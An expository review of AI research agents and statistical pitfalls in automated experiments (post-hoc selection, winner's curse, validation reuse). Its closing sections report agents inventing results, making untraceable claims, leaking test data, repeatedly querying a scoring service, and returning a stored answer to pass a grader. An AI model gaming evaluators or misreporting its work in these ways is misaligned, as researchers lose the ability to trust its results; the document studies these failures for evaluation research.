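Karpathy's basic loop tries one change at a time on the current best program. The team behind SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on cloud computers, gave a Claude Code agent 16 GPUs, which let it run experiments in parallel. Over eight hours it submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results. It often ran 10 to 13 at once, some of them in factorial grids, such as every combination of three values of one setting and four of another. The score improved from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte.

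SkyPilot's account says this can catch interactions that a one-at-a-time search would miss, but it doesn't identify any. Its main example is a wave that tested six model widths, which varied only one setting. The last 200 or so experiments tested combinations of four settings and yielded gains of less than 0.0001 each. By then the agent had presumably found most of the improvement available from those settings.

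The account also says that widening the model helped more than all the optimiser tuning combined. But the score improved by 0.022 during the first 200 experiments, which tuned the optimiser and other settings, and by only 0.004 while the agent explored width. Some of the later gains are uncertain too. Identical programs scored about 0.005 better on the faster of the two types of GPU, and the improved score in the next reported gain, of 0.002, was measured on the faster type. If the previous score was measured on the slower type, the hardware alone could explain the improvement.

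A much larger search followed in May. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Claude Code, with Opus 4.7, and Codex, with GPT-5.5, made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. They competed in a branch of the community project that Karpathy's agent had borrowed from. The goal there is to train a small language model to a target loss in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimiser and related settings. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with the human record of 2,990.

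The improvements were again better settings. The agents were good at tuning and at combining published methods, and they relied on new ideas that people posted during the competition. In one phase, when Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. The search also needed about 100 human interventions, most of them only to check what an agent was doing.

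The agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any, and Prime Intellect concludes that they lacked a good mental model of how components interact. It therefore had them remove components one at a time from each of the main programs, which took about 5% of all runs. For Claude's record program, removing parts that had become harmful and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

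The agents also rejected some methods too soon. When they tried a new optimiser, they sometimes adjusted the settings specific to it but kept a learning rate that suited the old one. Prime Intellect gives the example of Shampoo and SOAP, two related optimisers that did badly in the first round. SOAP later became part of both agents' best programs, so its early failure may have been due to poor tuning, although the rest of the program had also changed.

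METR (2026) compared agents with people on the main speedrun, in which contestants minimise training time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR graded the depth of each record's main idea by how original and difficult it was. People had contributed several deep ideas, including Muon, an optimiser that developers of much larger models later adopted. The four records credited partly to AI agents all had shallow or moderate ideas that adapted or imported existing techniques. The changes included more efficient GPU code and a higher minimum learning rate.

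METR warns that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since many recent human records were similar. The record history doesn't show how much people guided the agents or how many failed attempts came first. Shallow changes can also be very valuable. Shallow and moderate records together produced about a 21-fold speed-up, and the deeper ones produced a further factor of about 1.5. ScientistTwo's improvements to 86 published methods also started from existing work, and most of them belong with these better settings.

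### Rediscovering known techniques

Large runs often rediscover techniques that researchers already know. VentureBeat reports that Hyperspace, a network of volunteers' computers, ran 35 autoresearch agents overnight and completed 333 experiments. The agents shared their successes. One found that a standard way of setting the starting weights lowered the loss by 21%, and 23 others adopted it within hours. Within 17 hours, the agents had also rediscovered RMSNorm, a way of rescaling signals inside a network, and tied embeddings, in which a model uses the same table to read and write tokens.

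The article compares those 17 hours with the nearly eight years that human researchers took to formalise such techniques. But language models learn from text that describes both techniques, so an agent only has to recall them and test whether they help. The experiments confirm that the techniques work in these small programs, though they can't show that the agents would have invented them.

Most of the components that AblateCell lists as critical are ones the original papers had already presented as important. Such confirmation can still be useful when it tests a specific claim, as it does here.

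### CodeScientist's 19 discoveries

The systems above optimise a score, but Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) built *CodeScientist* to make discoveries about a field, in this case agents that act in simulated worlds. The system reads pairs of papers and a library of code for common tasks, then proposes experiments that it should be able to build. It generated about 2,000 ideas. An expert chose 50 and added brief comments, such as a suggestion for a better measure.

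The system then tried to build and run each experiment five separate times, for a total of 250 attempts. The average attempt took just over two hours and cost $4.23, and 41% finished successfully. The system reported 19 discoveries from ideas where at least one attempt gave an interesting result.

Three outside researchers read the papers the system had written. At least two of them judged 13 of the 19 discoveries to be minimally sound and at least incrementally new. One of the project's own researchers then inspected the code, repeated the experiments with more samples, and rejected seven of the 13, leaving six.

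One of the six findings is about a language model's confidence. The model predicted how a simulated world would change and rated how sure it was of each prediction. The relationship between its ratings and its accuracy varied in strength between attempts but was consistently weak. Jansen and colleagues note that other researchers had seen similar effects on other tasks, so this finding is best classed as a confirmation in a new setting.

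Another of the six is closer to a new regularity, though most people would have expected it. Language models predicted simple facts about a simulated world, such as whether something was true or false, better than they predicted descriptions that included text. Different attempts implemented and scored the test quite differently but generally found a difference in the same direction, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one program's details.

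One rejected discovery shows why someone had to read the code. The system reported that an agent did better if it checked its graph of the objects in its world and their relationships before using it. Two of the three reviewers considered the experiment sound. But neither the agent with the check nor the one without it ever used its graph, and both chose their actions at random, so the check couldn't have caused any difference the system measured.

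This was essentially an ablation, as were three other discoveries that compared an agent with and without one added part. The claim that a graph-based memory helped the agent survived the review. The claims about a map of connected locations and a history of recent actions did not, because the benefits disappeared when the researcher used more samples. So only one of these four claims survived, compared with five of the other 15.

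People also helped produce the six successes. When Jansen and colleagues ran the same 50 ideas without the expert's comments, they found only four of the six again. In an early trial with 100 ideas and no human input, two discoveries passed an internal review. These samples are small. The system also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so current agents would probably complete more of the experiments.

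### Explanations and general claims

No published account of these agent runs reports overturning an accepted explanation of why a method works. Most of the agents were told only to improve a score. The explanations agents did find mostly concerned faults in the experiments.

SkyPilot's agent noticed that identical programs scored differently on its two types of GPU, and attributed this to the faster type completing more training steps in each five-minute run. From then on, it screened ideas on the slower GPUs and retested the best ones on the faster ones. The explanation is very plausible, and running both types for the same number of steps would have tested it directly. Retesting also showed that some rankings depended on the hardware. Letting the learning rate fall to 3% of its starting value sometimes beat 5% on the slower GPUs but consistently lost on the faster ones.

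Station, one of the four AI systems in METR's list of records, discovered that the training program had been silently ignoring a setting for the size of the attention window, the stretch of text the model can look back over. People had missed the bug for months. A researcher who ablated that setting in the faulty program would have found no effect and might have concluded that window size didn't matter.

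Explanations are easier to get in ordinary software because the cause of a gain can often be measured directly. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a version of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's software for filling in web-page templates. About 120 experiments made it 53% faster on benchmarks, with 974 existing tests to catch changes that broke it. One change stored the text form of the numbers 0 to 999 in advance, which avoided creating 267 pieces of text each time a page was built. The result is still a better setting, but the count shows how the change saves work. Researchers can't tell in the same way from a bits-per-byte score why a different initialisation helps a neural network.

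A general claim also depends on how widely someone has tested it. In another project that Willison describes, Claude ran 90 experiments to make a very large language model fit on a laptop, partly by storing most of its weights in 2 bits each instead of 4. Claude reported that the output was "indistinguishable" from the 4-bit version's on its evaluations, though Willison thought the description of those evaluations was thin. The project's author, Dan Woods, later found that the 2-bit version could no longer call external tools properly, and went back to 4 bits.

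## How selecting among many noisy results creates false findings

Karpathy's agent kept 20 of about 700 changes, and together the 20 shortened the training of a larger model. Some of the 20 may have been useless, because scores vary between random seeds and a change that does nothing will sometimes beat the baseline. Keeping the high scorers among hundreds of variants is a form of *post-hoc selection* (choosing which results to report after seeing them), and it picks up lucky runs along with real improvements.

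### How much scores vary between seeds

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek. They compared training recipes using one run each, and when the scores disappointed them, they built five more datasets. Then they trained a model with one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a 7.7-point range that was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

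The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. The difference between two single runs varies more than either run does, with a standard deviation of √2 × 4.4, or 6.2 points. If the noise is normally distributed, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 6.2 points about a third of the time. The largest effect under study was 6.3 points, so one run per recipe was not enough to distinguish it from noise.

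The number of seeds that each recipe needs is roughly

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the effect to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. For 6.3 points the formula gives about 11 seeds per recipe. For 3.2 points it gives about 40, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could afford neither. Their σ is itself a rough figure from three runs, and since two scores were close together and one was far below, the noise may consist of occasional failed runs.

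Evaluating each trained model more times helps only a little if models trained with different seeds perform differently. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of network in a simulated grid world. Detecting a five-point gap between them would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per trained model and 36 with three.

The noise also depends on the setup. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports 26 runs of a version of autoresearch on a Mac mini, where the unchanged program completed only 20 training steps in five minutes. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.038 bits per byte. For a similar five-minute loop, *Large Discovery Models* (2026) gives a noise level of 0.0003 to 0.0005, about a hundred times smaller. On the Mac, halving the model's depth setting improved the score by about nine times the noise, which is large enough to detect in a single run. The last gains in SkyPilot's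 search were less than 0.0001 each and could easily be luck if its noise was similar to the smaller estimate.

Noise can hide an effect as well as imitate one. An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) concluded that training could not fix one of its agent's weaknesses in locating things on a screen, because the agent had scored 0 out of 14. The researchers withdrew the claim after running the same update with five seeds, which gave success rates from 0.00 to 0.86. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a self-training method raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others.

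Some effects are large enough to see despite the noise between random seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text for training a language model, with five seeds each. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, and the better method's worst run beat the other method's best run.

### Keeping every new record

The number of lucky results grows with the number of variants, and a few simple calculations show how fast. Suppose that an agent tries 700 changes, none of which has any effect, and runs each one once. Like autoresearch, it keeps every run that beats the best score so far. The first change has to beat only the baseline, and its chance is one in two. The second has to beat two earlier runs, and since any of the three is equally likely to be the best, its chance is one in three. The last has a chance of one in 701. The expected number of kept changes is

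1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 = H(701) − 1 ≈ 6.1,

where H(701) is the 701st harmonic number, the sum of 1/k for k from 1 to 701.

So the loop keeps about six useless changes, nearly half of them from the first 25 it tries. Gao and colleagues call this "champion pollution". The estimate assumes that the runs are independent, have the same noise distribution and never tie, but that distribution can have any shape. A lucky record also sets a higher score for every later change to beat, so the loop may reject real improvements.

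Six out of 700 is a low error rate. If the loop compared each change with the baseline's single score instead of the record, it would keep 350 on average. But comparing with the record protects less well when some changes do work. After a real improvement much larger than the noise, the new record is a typical score for the improved system, so the next useless change again has a one in two chance of beating it, the one after that has a one in three chance of setting a record, and so on. With three such improvements spread evenly over the 700 runs, the loop would also keep about 19 useless changes, for a total of 22 changes kept.

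By this calculation, two or three large improvements and a lot of luck could produce a list of 20 kept changes like Karpathy's. The true share of useful changes on his list is probably higher, because the calculation treats all the other changes as harmless, when many changes make a program worse and so rarely set a record.

### Testing each variant separately

Researchers could instead compare every variant with the baseline and report those that pass a statistical test. Suppose that 35 of the 700 changes are real improvements. The test has a level of 5%, meaning that a useless change passes 5% of the time, and a *power* of 50%, meaning that a real improvement passes half the time. The expected results are:

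| | Number | Chance of passing | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvements | 35 | 50% | 17.5 |
| Useless changes | 665 | 5% | 33.25 |
| Total | 700 | | 50.75 |

About two-thirds of the changes that pass are false positives. This share, the *false discovery rate*, is much higher than the 5% error rate of each test because useless changes far outnumber useful ones. If half the 700 changes were real improvements, the same test would pass 175 real ones and 17.5 false ones, and only 9% of the findings would be false.

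The number of real improvements is an assumption that nobody can check in advance. The 50% power is also high for a single run of the baseline and of each variant, because an improvement then has to be about 2.3 times the noise to have a 50% chance of passing. If the real improvements are only as large as the noise, the power falls to about 17%, and 85% of the findings are false.

The expected count of 33 false findings holds even if the tests aren't independent, but the actual count can be very different. If the baseline's one run comes out a standard deviation too low, about 61 useless changes pass, and if it comes out a standard deviation too high, usually none do.

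*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a loop accepts false improvements in practice. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest types. The loop kept the best change if it raised the program's score on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 repeats, the loop accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 (19%) brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples.

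The final programs were still about seven percentage points better than the original. A much stricter rule, which accepted about three changes per run instead of 13, reached nearly the same result with no false acceptances. The false acceptances therefore did little harm to the final programs, but a report that credited each accepted change with an improvement would have been wrong about one in five of those changes.

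### The winner's score

Selection also exaggerates the score of the top variant. If 700 variants have no effect and their scores vary around the same true value with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the best score will be about 3.1σ above that value on average. With the 4.4-point noise of the Greek study, the best of the 700 would look almost 14 points better than it is. That gain would typically disappear in a rerun with a new seed.

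The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of variants. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put it at 1.03σ for the best of four and 1.77σ for the best of 16. Averaging over seeds reduces it. With five seeds per variant, the best of 700 would look 1.4σ too good.

When variants differ in their real effects, some of the winner's lead is deserved. If the real effects are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of s, the share of its lead over the average variant that is real is

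s² / (s² + σ²)

on average. If the real effects vary as much as the noise, half the lead will disappear on a retest. Agents often test small refinements, whose effects may vary much less than the noise. When Hu and Tang picked the best of four rewritten prompts by scoring them on 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead survived on other questions, depending on the model and task.

### Reusing one validation set

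The calculations so far assume that each variant is designed without regard to earlier scores. But an agent uses those scores to design its next variant, which is then scored on the same validation data. Each choice can fit the program a little more closely to the quirks of that set, such as a few mislabelled examples, until the set is no longer a fair test.

Suppose 700 programs answer a validation set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. The best of them will score about 55%, purely through selection. Someone then uses the scores to build another program, which reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 700. This program will get about 75% of the 1,000 questions right, but only 50% of any new ones.

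Sun and colleagues distinguish this problem, choosing a variant by looking at the data used to test it, from picking the best of several variants and from testing many times. The last two errors would arise even with new data for every test, and standard corrections for multiple tests can handle them. Those corrections assume that nobody used the test's data to choose the variant.

Two works from 2015 laid much of the groundwork, as Sun and colleagues describe. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed that researchers can safely reuse a held-out set, even when they choose each test based on earlier results, provided the results reveal little about the data. In *The ladder*, Blum and Hardt dealt with competition leaderboards, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their score each time. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it significantly improves on the previous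 best.

Agents can overfit badly in this way. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and saw its prediction error after every attempt. Over 34 candidate methods, the error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a held-out seventh model, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00 points.

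In ordinary machine-learning practice, reusing the same test data has caused less overfitting than theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused image collections. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards.

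Bertran and colleagues tested Claude-based research agents on eight datasets, for up to several hundred iterations each. The validation scores stayed close to the held-out scores throughout. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the previous best. The researchers also summarised the agents' methods in at most 32 tokens and gave the summaries to fresh agents that had no access to the validation set. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the fresh agents came within 5% of the original score or beat it.

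These results suggest why overfitting is often mild. A successful method usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as an architecture and an optimiser, and so few choices can't hold much information about the random quirks of a validation set. The majority vote of coin-tossers is different because copying it requires knowing which of the 700 programs to reverse. Bertran and colleagues also produced severe overfitting on purpose, by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

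Selection inflates scores more when the validation set is small. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions for 20 generations and scored every rewrite on the same questions. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the validation set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. In another test, a newer model began with instructions that already worked well. Selection on 16 questions appeared to raise its accuracy by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but its held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

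Ordinary noise can also look like overfitting. Several earlier research agents did worse on test data the longer they searched. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) reproduced this decline with agents that chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. The decline disappeared when the researchers fixed the splits and scored every program themselves. Choosing the final program by its score on the data that guided the search then worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on data the search had not used, so the agents had probably not overfitted to the search data. Lucky splits and faulty scoring code better explain the earlier decline.

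### When the full method is the lucky run

An ablation table can mislead even if it reports every run. Every row compares a reduced version with the same full-method score, so if that score is high by chance, every removal looks harmful. Suppose a method has four useless components, and researchers run the full method and each single removal once. All four components will appear to help whenever the full method gets the best of the five scores. This happens one time in five, but would happen only one time in sixteen if each comparison used its own run of the full method.

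The problem is much worse if the full method was chosen by a search. Suppose it is the best of the baseline and the 700 useless variants, and researchers reuse its winning score in the table. They then remove ten useless components, one at a time, with one new run each. The table will show a loss for all ten unless one of the new runs beats the winning score, and the chance that none does is 701/711, or about 99%. The average loss will be about 3.1 standard deviations. The researchers need to rerun the full method, because repeating the ten removals with more seeds would only make the losses look more certain.

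The opposite error occurs when researchers add parts to an unlucky baseline. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a small language model at home and on rented computers, and tested eight changes to it with one run each. Six of them lowered the loss. He then retrained the unchanged baseline. With the same seed, it produced exactly the same weights, so repeating a run this way reveals nothing about noise. Six runs with other random choices all gave a lower loss than the original, which turned out to be the worst of seven. The table compares the six apparent gains with those measured from the average of the seven runs:

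| Change | Gain over original baseline | Gain over average of seven runs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision | 0.013 | −0.005 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.014 | −0.004 |
| Bias terms in attention | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Different weight decay | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| No dropout | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| New learning-rate schedule | 0.090 | 0.072 |

The first three gains vanish or nearly vanish. The other three are at least 2.5 times the baseline runs' standard deviation of about 0.012, so they are more likely to be real, although each changed version was run only once.

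### Health surveys and the papers they produce

The same kind of selection can happen across many research groups. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from thousands of Americans. The data are public, and free software can load them into an analysis program. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 papers that used the survey to link one health condition to one factor, such as vitamin D or sleep. An average of four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 up to 9 October.

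Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated papers) contributed to the surge, though they did not establish who or what wrote the papers. Many authors also used only part of the data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the available years. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other using data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had relevant data from 1999 to 2020. Researchers who try several ranges of years have more chances to find a significant result.

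Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers that each reported a statistically significant association. None corrected for the other tests. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one set and corrected for the false discovery rate, 13 remained significant, including only one of the two on physical activity.

The figure of 13 depends on the correction method. The researchers used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is conservative because it allows for any relationship between the tests. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have kept all 28, since every published p-value was below 5%. Neither procedure can correct for tests that researchers ran but didn't publish. The latest survey has more than 700 variables, and testing 700 variables unrelated to depression would produce about 35 significant results by chance.

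Chance alone poorly explains the strongest associations. If the variables were unrelated, 700 tests should produce fewer than one p-value below 0.001 on average, but 12 of the 28 published results were below that threshold. Those 12 associations may still not reflect causes of depression, because illness, income and diet each affect many of the survey's measurements.

Researchers also publish the same analyses repeatedly. According to *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, the number of NHANES papers that examined the same factor and health outcome as another paper rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. These papers draw on the same survey, often on the same participants, so agreement among them is much weaker confirmation than agreement with a study of new people would be.

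## Errors observed in automated experiments

Choosing the best of many noisy runs can produce a false finding even when every run is sound. Agents also make mistakes within the runs, such as swapping the dataset, describing a method that the code doesn't contain, or inventing a number. A more precise experiment specification would have prevented some of these errors, but agents made others despite clear instructions.

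### An audit of two AI scientists

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that carries out a research project and writes the paper. They looked for four faults: picking easy benchmarks, using test data during training, reporting only the more favourable metric, and choosing which experiment to report after seeing the test results. To prevent the systems from relying on remembered answers, the researchers invented a classification task in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, for example that a row must contain exactly three triangles.

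To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers gave each one 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty and asked it to pick four. The datasets had random names and appeared in a new order each time. Each was listed with its best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 took 47.1% of its datasets from the easiest level. When the researchers hid the previous scores, that share fell to 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread. A specification that names the datasets would prevent both errors.

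To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the program had used the test labels. Neither system had done so in any of its 20 runs, but The AI Scientist-v2 still exceeded the limit in five runs, scoring 100% in three. In those five runs it had tested its method on part of the data or on new data that it generated. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned it.

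The task prompt already included a script for loading the full dataset, so clearer instructions alone might not have helped, but an evaluator that loads the test data itself would have helped. The error could invalidate an ablation, because if the baseline runs on the real data and a variant runs on an easier substitute, the difference in their scores doesn't measure the component's effect.

For the third fault, the researchers defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many colours. They then mislabelled test examples to lower one score more than the other. When the prompt listed the shape-weighted score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When the prompt listed the colour-weighted score first, it reported both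 scores in 17 runs and only the shape-weighted score in three. The shape-weighted score was the higher one in all three, but a pattern this small could easily be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and used another measure, such as the training loss. The prompt had defined both metrics, so here too a fixed evaluator would have been more reliable than a better description.

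### Choosing results after seeing them

The fourth test did find a bias. In both systems, the step that judges finished experiments and selects one to build on or report is given the test scores. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that they ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score, and ran the selection step again. A step that relied on validation scores would have made the same choices as before.

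| Experiment selected (200 trials per column) | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Rejecting a method that does well in validation but badly on the test can be reasonable, since the gap may point to a bug. But that doesn't justify choosing the method with the worst validation score, as The AI Scientist-v2 did in nearly half the trials. The experiment shows what the selection steps respond to, but it doesn't measure how much they inflate published scores. The inflation is probably smaller in ordinary projects, where validation and test scores mostly agree.

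A specification could state that only validation scores count, but it would be safer to withhold the test scores from the system until it has made its choice.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these four tests on newer systems. The closest recent work, *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested nine systems on a project on decoding movement from brain recordings. The systems included the coding agent Codex with GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model. The project required ten claims, each with its own success criterion. In the first of two rounds, systems reported success on as many as eight claims, but none met the criteria for more than four. The evaluation used only one project, and language models did the judging.

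The general-purpose agents scored higher in every run when Jiang and colleagues started each stage from what the original paper had produced up to that point, instead of from the agent's own earlier work. This suggests that some failures in the experiments began with a poor plan, which a good specification could replace.

### Where code, measurement and claim came apart

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined a much wider range of work. They drew 100 tasks from published research in seven fields and gave each to eight models, for a total of 800 runs of up to about four hours. Seventy tasks were open questions, and the other thirty had a target score to beat. A judging agent built on Claude Opus 5 compared each report with the code, logs and data behind it and looked for 45 kinds of fault. It found an average of 16 kinds per run. These are the ones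 that matter most for an ablation:

| Fault | Share of all runs | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't implement the described method | 72.1% | 54–87% |
| The metric doesn't fit the aim of the research | 68.1% | 64–74% |
| The test is circular or relies on a shortcut | 69.0% | 64–74% |
| A strong baseline or a proper ablation is missing | 46.8% | 36–64% |
| The conclusion doesn't follow from the results | 77.5% | 72–81% |
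| A claim can't be traced to any run | 60.5% | 46–77% |
| Results are invented | 15.6% | 3–36% |

One agent, running on MiniMax-M3, compared a small tree-based forecasting model with a neural network and reported that the tree model's error was one-eighth of the neural network's. But the code gave recent values of the forecast quantity only to the tree model, and the agent then found that the value from one hour earlier was the strongest predictor. The agent had meant to change the type of model but had also changed the inputs. A specification that listed the input columns as fixed would have let a program catch the difference.

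In another run, GPT-5-mini reported that removing half the weights of a small network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The results file lists 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after this ablation. The agent had halved the figure while writing the report because it assumed the hardware would skip the removed weights. If the specification had required every number in the report to reference an entry in the results file, a simple script could have found the mismatch.

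Some mistakes distort individual scores more than the comparison between them. Qwen3.7-Max divided by the wrong dimension when it averaged the errors of several weather forecasts, which made every error 41% too large. The ranking of the forecasts was still correct because the mistake affected them all equally. An ablation that uses the same evaluator for every variant is protected in the same way, although testing the evaluator would have prevented the mistake.

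The most common fault, present in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent noticed a serious problem and left it in place. One agent reported that a simple model predicted heating and cooling loads 22.4% better than a neural network, but the network did little better than always predicting the average of the training data. When the agent reviewed its own report, it called this finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still began with it. A specification that required a minimum score from the baseline network would have stopped the comparison before the agent wrote it up.

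Fei and colleagues conclude that current models lack the habit of checking their work and acting on what they find. They did not test whether a stricter procedure could make up for this, such as blocking a report until the agent fixes the problem or withdraws the claim.

The percentages are probably too high. The judge's instructions were to list 25 to 40 separate problems per run, and a checking program rejected analyses that listed too few. After a rejection, the judge had to find at least five more. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, about 15% of the judge's labels were wrong, and the researchers had used the same 50 runs to refine the list of faults. In the audit of ScientistTwo's papers, the method didn't match the code in only 22% of papers. The systems and audits differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither the judge's percentages nor the 22% should be treated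 as a general error rate. The differences between models are more informative, since the same judge assessed every model.

### Errors in reading an ablation

An agent may also have to interpret ablations that someone else ran. *Act As a Real Researcher* tests this with two tasks. In the first, a co-author has drafted the table for the vision-language model with three modules, and the agent has to summarise it in a paragraph. The agent is supposed to check the configuration files and logs in the same folder to see whether the experimenters ran the versions listed in the table, and to correct the summary if they didn't.

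The second task supplies 150 logs and a draft that ranks three components. The draft gives scores for six of the eight possible combinations, each averaged over 25 seeds:

| Components present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.601 |
| C | 0.679 |
| A | 0.780 |
| A and C | 0.856 |
| A and B | 0.902 |
| A, B and C | 0.981 |

The draft calls A the most critical component and claims that removing it always lowers accuracy, "across all configurations". But the table lacks results for B alone and B with C, the only combinations that have B without A, so it can't show what A adds when B is present. If B alone scored 0.88 (a hypothetical figure), adding A would raise accuracy by only about 0.02, much less than the 0.12 gained by adding B to A.

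If the specification listed all eight planned combinations, a script could immediately find the two missing ones. The record should also give a reason for each missing run, because the run may have crashed or someone may have left it out on purpose, for example if component B does not work without component A.

Both tasks belong to a group that tests scientific judgement. In the main evaluation, 16 combinations of a model and agent software each passed between 44.1% and 64.7% of its tasks. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Mini-SWE-Agent, passed 68.3% of all 82 tasks. Results varied widely between individual tasks, so the group scores are only a rough guide to how well agents interpret ablation results. Of 20 combinations, including some with older models, 80% passed a task on discovering an interaction and 45% passed one on auditing a reproduction.

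### Invented results and altered evaluators

In Liu and colleagues' reproduction test, agents made up results in three cases, two where the agent worked from the paper and its code and one where it worked from the structured artifact. The researchers hid the published numbers, but that doesn't stop an agent from inventing its own, and neither would a more detailed specification. It would help to count a score only if a logged run produced it.

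A specification that requires a number that isn't available can make an agent more likely to invent one. MiniMax-M3 was combining the results of several feeding trials, but one paper's figures were inside images it couldn't read. It estimated the missing averages from assumed typical weights, then reported combined effects with confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047. Some of its other inputs were genuine, and the code comments called the step a reconstruction. A field that accepted "not available" would have let the agent finish the task honestly.

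Some models invent results far more often than others. Fei and colleagues' judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. Unsupported conclusions were about equally common in all three, so using a more capable model may fix the problem of invented results but not that of unsupported conclusions.

Agents are also poor at spotting other people's fabrications. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher*, the agent reviews a manuscript with fake data, in which every reported result ends in the same decimal digits. Only Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code noticed. In another task, a supervisor tells the agent to change an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.85 to fit the hypothesis. Only 40% of the combinations of model and agent software passed, but failing didn't always mean falsifying the data. Kimi K2.6 left the file alone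 and explained that the change would be scientific misconduct, but it failed because its reply contained none of the phrases that the grading program counted as a refusal.

Other agents used real measurements in the evaluation but defeated its purpose. Fei and colleagues' judge found leaked test data or fitting to the grader in 81 runs. If all 81 were among the 240 runs with a target score, about one in three of those runs would be affected. GLM-5.2 queried the official scoring service 128 times while tuning its classifiers' thresholds, which turned the test set into a validation set. A limit on scored submissions would have prevented this if the scoring service had enforced it.

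In a task on correcting errors in quantum computers, an agent had to find the best of many configurations. It submitted a program that returned a stored answer and ran the real search only with a setting that the grader never used. The instructions had asked for a search, so the specification wasn't at fault.

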